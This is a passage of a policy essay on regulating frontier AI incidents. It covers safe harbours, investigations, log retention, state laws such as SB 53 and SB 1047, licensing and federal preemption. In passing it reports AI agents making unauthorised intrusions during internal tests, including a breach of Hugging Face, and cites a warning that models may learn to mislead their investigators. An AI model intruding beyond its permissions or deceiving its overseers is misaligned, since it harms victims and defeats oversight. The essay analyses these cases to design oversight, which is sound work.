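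Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict how officials may share what they learn about a company's internal use of AI. An alarming finding may concern national security, and a state emergency office has neither the expertise nor the authority to handle that. Governments could also share reports across borders. Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with other countries that sign suitable agreements, so American officials could learn of an incident first reported in Brussels.

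### What would a safe harbour protect?

A safe harbour can protect the report, the company's earlier conduct, or both, and it can bind a regulator, a court or a private victim. These differences determine who bears the burden of encouraging the company to report candidly.

| Promise to a company that reports | Whom it binds | Cost to a victim who sues |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller official fine, or none | The regulator | None directly |
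| Nobody may sue the company for having made the report | Courts and private parties | Little, because claims about the incident itself survive |
| Nobody may use the report as evidence | Courts and private parties | The victim must prove the case in other ways |
| Nobody may sue over the incident | Everyone | Loss of compensation |

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggests safe harbours for liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also describes a bond-like arrangement in which developers would pay money in advance and gradually get it back by participating in good faith. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours for candid, early reports. A pilot is sensible because nobody knows how many incidents companies would disclose only in return for protection.

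An example with invented figures shows how reporting affects the value of a victim's claim. Suppose an agent does $5 million of damage to a business. If the business can use the developer's report in court, it has an 80% chance of winning that sum, so its claim is worth $4 million. Without the report, its chance is 30% and the claim is worth $1.5 million. If the developer hides the incident, there is a 20% chance that someone exposes it and the business can then bring the case with an 80% chance of winning, so the claim is worth $0.8 million on average.

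A rule could bar the use of the report in court but require the developer to tell the business what happened. If the developer would otherwise have stayed silent, this rule raises the value of the business's claim from $0.8 million to $1.5 million. If the developer would have reported anyway, the business loses $2.5 million. Assuming every developer reports once it has this protection, victims gain on average only if fewer than about 22% would have reported without it.

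Legislators can reduce this drawback by protecting the report but not the logs, emails and other records behind it. The business could still demand those records in a lawsuit, and could use the notice to work out what to ask for. The protection should also end if the company lied, knew about the fault and left it unrepaired, or reported only after learning that someone else was about to report it.

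The Trump administration has moved towards leniency without yet settling these details. *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that officials of the Super Intelligence Force met federal agencies at the White House on 12 November 2026. The officials urged agencies to relax their policies on cyber liability and to cap regulatory liability for the next 12 months or longer. They argued that old standards for taking action over cyber incidents might be out of date and deter companies from sharing important information.

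The account comes from one official, who asked for anonymity because the meeting was private. It describes advice to agencies, so no company could rely on it in court. Emergent called the advice a "12-month liability safe harbor", which makes it sound more definite than it was.

*美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026) reports that the White House memo of 7 December would ease legal liability for companies and individuals who make voluntary reports, adding to a 2015 law that already gives some immunity to companies that share information about cyber threats with the federal government. Congress had extended that law only until 11 December. Because the memo emphasizes voluntary reports, a company that reports because California requires it could get less protection than one that had no duty to report.

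A safe harbour from official fines is easier to justify when a developer that reports an incident must still compensate the people its agents harmed. In October the administration was relying on legal liability to keep AI safe. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expected this to cause disputes over who pays for the damage. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported that experts doubt US law covers rogue agents at all. The main federal hacking law, for example, requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access, which is hard to show if nobody told the agent to do it. If regulators promise leniency while victims have no clear right to sue, a developer could report an intrusion and pay almost nothing for it.

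### Who should investigate?

The developer has the records and understands its own systems, so it will always do part of the investigation, but it also has a stake in the findings. Fischer and Presta note that OpenAI allowed METR to investigate the Hugging Face breach. GovAI found that such voluntary investigations had produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions open. It recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

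An independent investigator could be the regulator, a private firm or a separate public body. A regulator can compel answers, but may be reluctant to find that its own rules were at fault. A private firm can start quickly and hire experts, but may want more work from the companies it investigates. A separate public body with no power to fine anyone, like the one that investigates air accidents, might get franker answers, but keeping a full team for a handful of cases a year would be expensive. It could instead keep a small permanent staff that chooses and hires experts for each case and publishes their conflicts of interest.

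Investigators also need independence from politicians. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. The centre would be an obvious choice to investigate AI incidents. People would trust its findings less if they suspected that the White House could influence them, especially if the case involved a company that the president had praised or attacked.

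Investigators can do little if the evidence has been deleted. GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. Sidhu and colleagues propose keeping technical records, such as the agent's actions, its instructions and any change in its permissions, and records of human decisions, including who approved a test and how staff passed on warnings. The records of human decisions matter because a log of the agent's actions cannot show why nobody acted on an alert. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January intrusion, so a company that deleted its logs after 90 days would have lost the evidence. Keeping logs longer increases the privacy risk, because they can contain customers' conversations, but logs of tests and internal work involve few customers and could be kept longer.

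Matias and Zhang warn that training can reward models for misleading the people who test or investigate them, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise the problem. Records that the agent could not alter therefore give investigators better evidence of what happened than the agent's own explanation.

GovAI also recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to the company running it. Developers could keep a register of the internet addresses their test systems use, which an authority could search when a victim reported an attack. With such a register, Hugging Face might have learned within hours that the intruder came from OpenAI. The register would not identify an agent that had moved to someone else's computer, or a criminal's copy of an open model.

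### Who has to learn from the report?

GovAI would require a developer to plan how it will fix a failure, have someone check that it did, and make sure the lessons reach the rest of the industry. The companies already have one channel for sharing lessons. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The agreement covers national security and public safety risks, but outsiders know little about how members use it. The forum's brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, calls for timely notice to the right people.

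A private channel lets companies share details they would never publish, but independent testers, smaller developers and makers of open models may not belong to it. These groups can make the same mistakes, as Irregular's tests for Anthropic and OpenAI showed.

An authority could fill the gap with short alerts that describe a fault and how to check for it, leaving out the developer's name and any details that would help an attacker. After the first Claude intrusions, for example, it could have sent everyone who tests AI agents a one-sentence alert to confirm that supposedly offline systems have no internet connection.

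Developers may not act on an alert, so the law could require them to reply within 30 days, stating whether they had the same fault and what they did about it. For an urgent fault, the deadline could be a few days. The replies would also show the authority how common the fault was, including at companies that had never reported an incident.

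## Are narrow rules too weak, or already too much?

Some critics consider narrow rules too weak because a warning, even one that reaches every developer within a day, comes only after something has gone wrong. Others consider the rules excessive and point out that the reporting laws already in force prevented none of the incidents of 2026.

### Would a catastrophe give any warning?

If an AI model helps someone release an engineered virus, a report filed afterwards will come too late. Reporting can prevent a disaster only if smaller failures with the same cause come first and somebody fixes that cause in time. To use invented figures, if three in four catastrophes would follow a near miss that a developer reports, and developers then fix the cause two times in three, reporting would prevent half of all catastrophes. If only one in four would follow a reported near miss, reporting would prevent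 a sixth.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a clear warning can fail to prevent another accident. After one of the planes crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more crashes over the fleet's life. The agency had the power to ground the plane but let it fly while Boeing worked on a repair. A second crash in March 2019 killed 157 people. The agency had also certified the aircraft before it carried passengers, so the case is a problem for supporters of licensing too.

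### What SB 1047 would have done

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, said in September that California should have kept SB 1047. He has since won Nancy Pelosi's old seat in Congress. "We need to slow this down," he said of AI development, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). His campaign received more than $3 million from a group that Anthropic helps fund, though he denies that this influenced his views.

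SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. A developer would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor each year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. KQED reported that the attorney general could have held developers liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. In serious cases the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, that would have been $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's maximum.

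Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest models, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Newsom Vetoes Controversial CA AI Bill*. He argued that smaller models might be just as dangerous and that the bill ignored whether people were using a model in a risky setting. OpenAI and Pelosi had both urged the veto, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI wanted the federal government to set the rules and warned that businesses might leave California.

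A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold, so his objection applies to that law too. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) similarly argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it in frontier models. But a hospital regulator could not have stopped OpenAI's agents, because no customer was using them.

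SB 1047 was more likely than SB 53 to cover the Hugging Face breach. SB 1047's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and it didn't require injury or deception. The incident still had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that it did. The bill's shutdown requirement would have added little, because OpenAI could already stop its tests and its staff advised that stopping was unnecessary.

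### A duty of care, a licence or an emergency stop

In September 2026, senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers of the most capable models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the senators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

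The bill's main difficulty is the word "reasonable". OpenAI could say it acted reasonably on 5 July by taking the compromised service offline. An auditor could reply that the company restarted its tests two days later without understanding what the agents had done. That argument may prevent a breach if the auditor makes it on 8 July, but a court that hears it two years later can only decide who pays.

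Licensing would put the burden of proof on the developer. In 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an agency to license powerful models, although he later opposed requiring approval before release. New York's legislature passed a partial version, the RAISE Act, in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the act, as first passed, would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks.

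Requiring a licence to release a model would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because it happened during an internal test. To cover such cases, licensing would have to require approval before developers train or test a model. The licensing agency would need a reliable way to tell a safe model from a dangerous one, but METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods could detect a higher risk. Supporters of licensing can answer that developers shouldn't build a model if nobody can show it is safe, while opponents can argue that an agency with no good test will either approve everything or stop everything.

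Emergency powers would require less of officials, who would only have to judge whether a particular failure justified a pause. In a September order, Newsom asked state agencies how to require a "kill switch", an idea from the bill he had vetoed, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). By November he was promoting a switch that could halt dangerous releases, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

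Kay (2026) reported in *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations* that such a switch might not be technically feasible. A company can turn off a model on its own servers, but not a copy that someone has stolen or downloaded. An order to stop testing is simpler, because the company only has to obey it. But emergency powers depend on prompt reporting. If OpenAI had promptly reported the events of 5 July, an official with the power to order a stop could have halted the tests before the breach began.

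### Does a light rule delay a stronger one?

A weak law can do harm if people rely on it. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed which employees it protects. An engineer who had heard only that the law protects whistleblowers might speak up and then discover that it did not cover their job.

The law could also let legislators feel they have dealt with the problem. In February 2026, Wiener said SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Seven months later, he regretted the loss of its predecessor.

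There has been little sign of delay since then. New York's negotiators had removed an audit requirement from the RAISE Act, but Illinois enacted one. According to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July, before the Hugging Face breach began, so it did not take a scandal to produce a stronger law. After the summer's incidents, Newsom and OpenAI both asked for more.

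Defenders of SB 53, including Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, usually argue that it produces the evidence needed for stronger laws. It has not done so yet. The calls for stronger rules followed voluntary disclosures and news reports, and California's first summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027. If the definition of a reportable incident remains narrow, the summary may contain almost nothing, and readers could wrongly conclude that little had gone wrong.

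### The case for leaving it to the companies

President Trump said in September that existing law already lets the government regulate and prosecute technology companies, and he called demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy". His administration's main response to the incidents was the voluntary White House accord. The argument for this approach is that companies understand their own systems, general laws already punish harm, and new rules could slow American developers while Chinese developers continue at the same pace.

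The administration's conduct weakens the argument. When Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October, Trump's task force demanded that all AI companies report incidents immediately, so it evidently wanted information it was not getting under existing law. Some Republicans also want more regulation. Senator Josh Hawley, for example, plans a bill to make companies liable for attacks by their agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

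Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, makes a more general case for self-regulation. He argues that legislatures move slowly and technical definitions expire, so "regulatory text ages faster than the technology it purports to discipline" (quoted in City Journal, a magazine of the conservative Manhattan Institute). The difficulty of defining a frontier model supports his argument. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad definition will burden fairly harmless models.

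California's SB 53 failed to cover a major incident about six months after taking effect because of what legislators and the governor agreed to leave out. Although the failure seems to fit Gavoor's description, the law's age did not cause it, since the 2024 text of SB 1047, an earlier bill, came closer to covering the incident.

Gavoor also observes that companies regulate themselves partly to avoid government regulation. If so, a government that rules out regulation removes one of their reasons to behave well. City Journal's preferred model is FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, it can expel them, and the SEC must approve most of its rules. A similar body for AI would need an act of Congress and would be much stricter than the White House accord.

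### Paperwork and Fryer's menu

The economist Roland Fryer argued in the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2026 that uniform disclosure rules create paperwork without revealing which companies are dangerous. The blog aritang summarises his example from Illinois, where a ban on discriminatory AI in hiring led firms to drop algorithms that had judged applicants better than people did. The firms feared being sued under a vague law.

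Fryer would let each company choose either to open itself fully to a certified auditor in return for lighter rules, or to keep its secrets and pay for all the harm it causes. The regulator could learn about a company's risk from its choice, because a dangerous company can be expected to avoid the auditor.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the first track costs $15 million a year, plus a $500 million penalty if the auditor finds a hidden danger. A safe developer causes an average of $40 million of harm a year, and a risky one causes $200 million. The auditor catches the risky developer 60% of the time.

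| Developer | Open to the auditor | Secrecy with full liability | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $15m | $40m | Auditor |
| Risky | $15m + 60% × $500m = $315m | $200m | Liability |

The menu works here only if the auditor catches at least 37% of risky developers. Otherwise, they would choose the first track and pass as safe. The second track fails if the company cannot pay. If the risky developer's $200 million in expected harm comes from a one-in-1,000 chance of $200 billion of harm, a company worth $20 billion faces an expected cost of only $20 million. According to the summary, some companies, especially start-ups, also do not know how risky they are.

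Fryer's criticism applies better to safety frameworks than to incident reports. Every large developer has to publish a framework, and a careless company can write a good one. Only companies that have had incidents have to report them, so the reports distinguish between companies, though they may make a company with good monitoring look worse. A legislature could offer Fryer's two tracks and require incident reports on both.

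### Costs, conflicting laws and free speech

Trump argued in his executive order on state AI laws that 50 different regimes would be hardest on start-ups, according to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, lists New York's RAISE Act among the ten worst kinds of state AI policy and complains of paperwork and unclear reporting requirements.

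Few start-ups will meet the frontier laws' compute threshold, because training a model that large costs at least tens of millions of dollars. A company with that budget can afford to fill in California's short form. The laws would do more harm if they made companies so cautious that lawyers delayed useful products or discouraged staff from writing down their doubts. Nobody has yet measured these effects for the frontier laws.

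The three state laws also conflict less than critics suggest. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The GW Regulatory Studies Center finds that they share their scope, definitions and main duties and form a coherent regime. OpenAI, which warned of a patchwork of state laws in 2024, has since endorsed the shared approach as "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Companies can manage the remaining differences by meeting the shortest deadline and commissioning the Illinois audit.

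Critics often cite the number of bills instead. Adam Thierer of R Street told Congress in 2025 that more than 1,000 were pending. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) replied that only 219 became law that year, about 21% of those active. Neither number measures conflict, because many of the laws have nothing to do with frontier developers.

Thierer's stronger objection is that companies everywhere end up following the rules of the strictest large state. This would spare them a patchwork of state laws, but Californians would be choosing rules for people in Ohio, who cannot vote in California. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that some state AI bills may also be unconstitutional because their costs to other states far outweigh their local benefits. Courts may disagree, since in 2023 the Supreme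 Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states bore most of the cost.

Compelled speech could be a more serious legal problem. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Courts usually let the government make companies disclose plain facts about a product, but they are stricter when it makes companies state opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

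A developer could argue that a published assessment of catastrophic risk is likewise an opinion on a disputed subject. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation because it requires disclosure without dictating what a model may output. Requiring an incident report is even easier to defend, since the report mostly describes what happened and goes privately to an official. Requiring the company to predict future catastrophes from the incident would be harder to defend.

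### Should federal law override the states?

Congress can pass a law that displaces state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. Two attempts to preempt state AI laws had failed by April 2026, according to *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026). The Senate's duty-of-care bill would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal framework must preempt state law because a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing. Wiener opposes broad preemption and says that states serve as laboratories for policy.

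A national rule would let companies send one report to one office, which could employ more specialists than a state and receive classified information. It would also cover developers regardless of which states they did business in. But if Congress overrode the state laws before its own rule was working, American authorities might receive no reports.

That gap could last for years. In March 2022, Congress ordered a national rule on reporting cyber incidents, and the responsible agency took two years to propose one. The details of preemption therefore matter as much as the principle.

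| Design | What happens to state laws | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate preemption | They lapse when Congress acts | There may be no working rule for years |
| Delayed preemption | They lapse when federal reporting begins | Companies must prepare for two systems |
| Temporary preemption | Congress suspends them for a fixed period | The agency may spend most of it writing rules |
| Federal minimum | Stricter ones survive | Companies still face some differences |

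In June, representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If the proposal's rules took as long as the cyber rule, two of those years would pass before the agency had a draft. Delayed preemption keeps most of the benefits of a single rule and avoids the gap. It would also give companies a reason to want the federal agency to finish quickly.

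A deal may be possible, because each side can block the other. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that many members of the new Congress want heavy regulation but need a bill that can survive Trump's veto, and he sees an opening for light rules. Those who want stronger rules could reasonably insist that any such bill leave state laws in place until the federal rules work.

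### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark think governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and industry lacks the democratic authority to decide what the rules should achieve. They propose that a government set the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that can show they achieve it. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would write its own detailed rules, monitor the company and penalise violations.

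The private regulators compete for customers, so they have a reason to invent cheaper and better methods, such as software that samples a company's records automatically. The government audits the regulators and can take away their licences. For frontier developers, the government might set a maximum rate of unauthorised intrusions during tests and let the private regulators work out how to keep developers below it. Jack Clark, one of the proposal's two creators, works at Anthropic, which would be a customer of these regulators.

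Companies may choose the most lenient regulator. An experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, reported by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, shows how serious that danger can be. Auditors the plants chose and paid often falsely reported that pollution was just within the legal limit. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and checked some of their readings, the auditors reported more honestly and the plants polluted less.

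Random assignment would reduce the danger, but it would also remove most of the competition that makes a market attractive. The United States also has only about six leading developers. If they shared three private regulators, each regulator would have two clients on average and could lose half its income by offending one. The government would still need incident reports to tell whether a private regulator was meeting a target for limiting intrusions.

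### Disagreements about facts and about risk

Some of these disputes are about facts. People who trust reporting tend to expect smaller failures before a catastrophe, while supporters of licensing doubt that there will be time to learn from them. Fryer's menu and regulatory markets both depend on how well auditors can detect danger. The argument over state laws depends partly on what companies spend to comply with them.

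Suppose a licensing law would halve the yearly chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, but would delay products worth $20 billion a year. If the chance is now 1%, the law saves $50 billion a year on average and is clearly worthwhile. If it is 0.1%, the law saves only $5 billion. Two legislators who disagree about which figure is right have a factual dispute, but other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts.

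Suppose both accept 0.1%. One may still support the law because humanity might never recover from the disaster, which makes it worth paying four times the average loss to avoid, much as a family pays more for fire insurance than it expects to claim. The other may answer that the delayed products include medicines, and that patients who die waiting for them cannot recover either. In most countries, AI developers now settle this question themselves when they decide whether to train or release a model, although many of the people at risk are not their customers.
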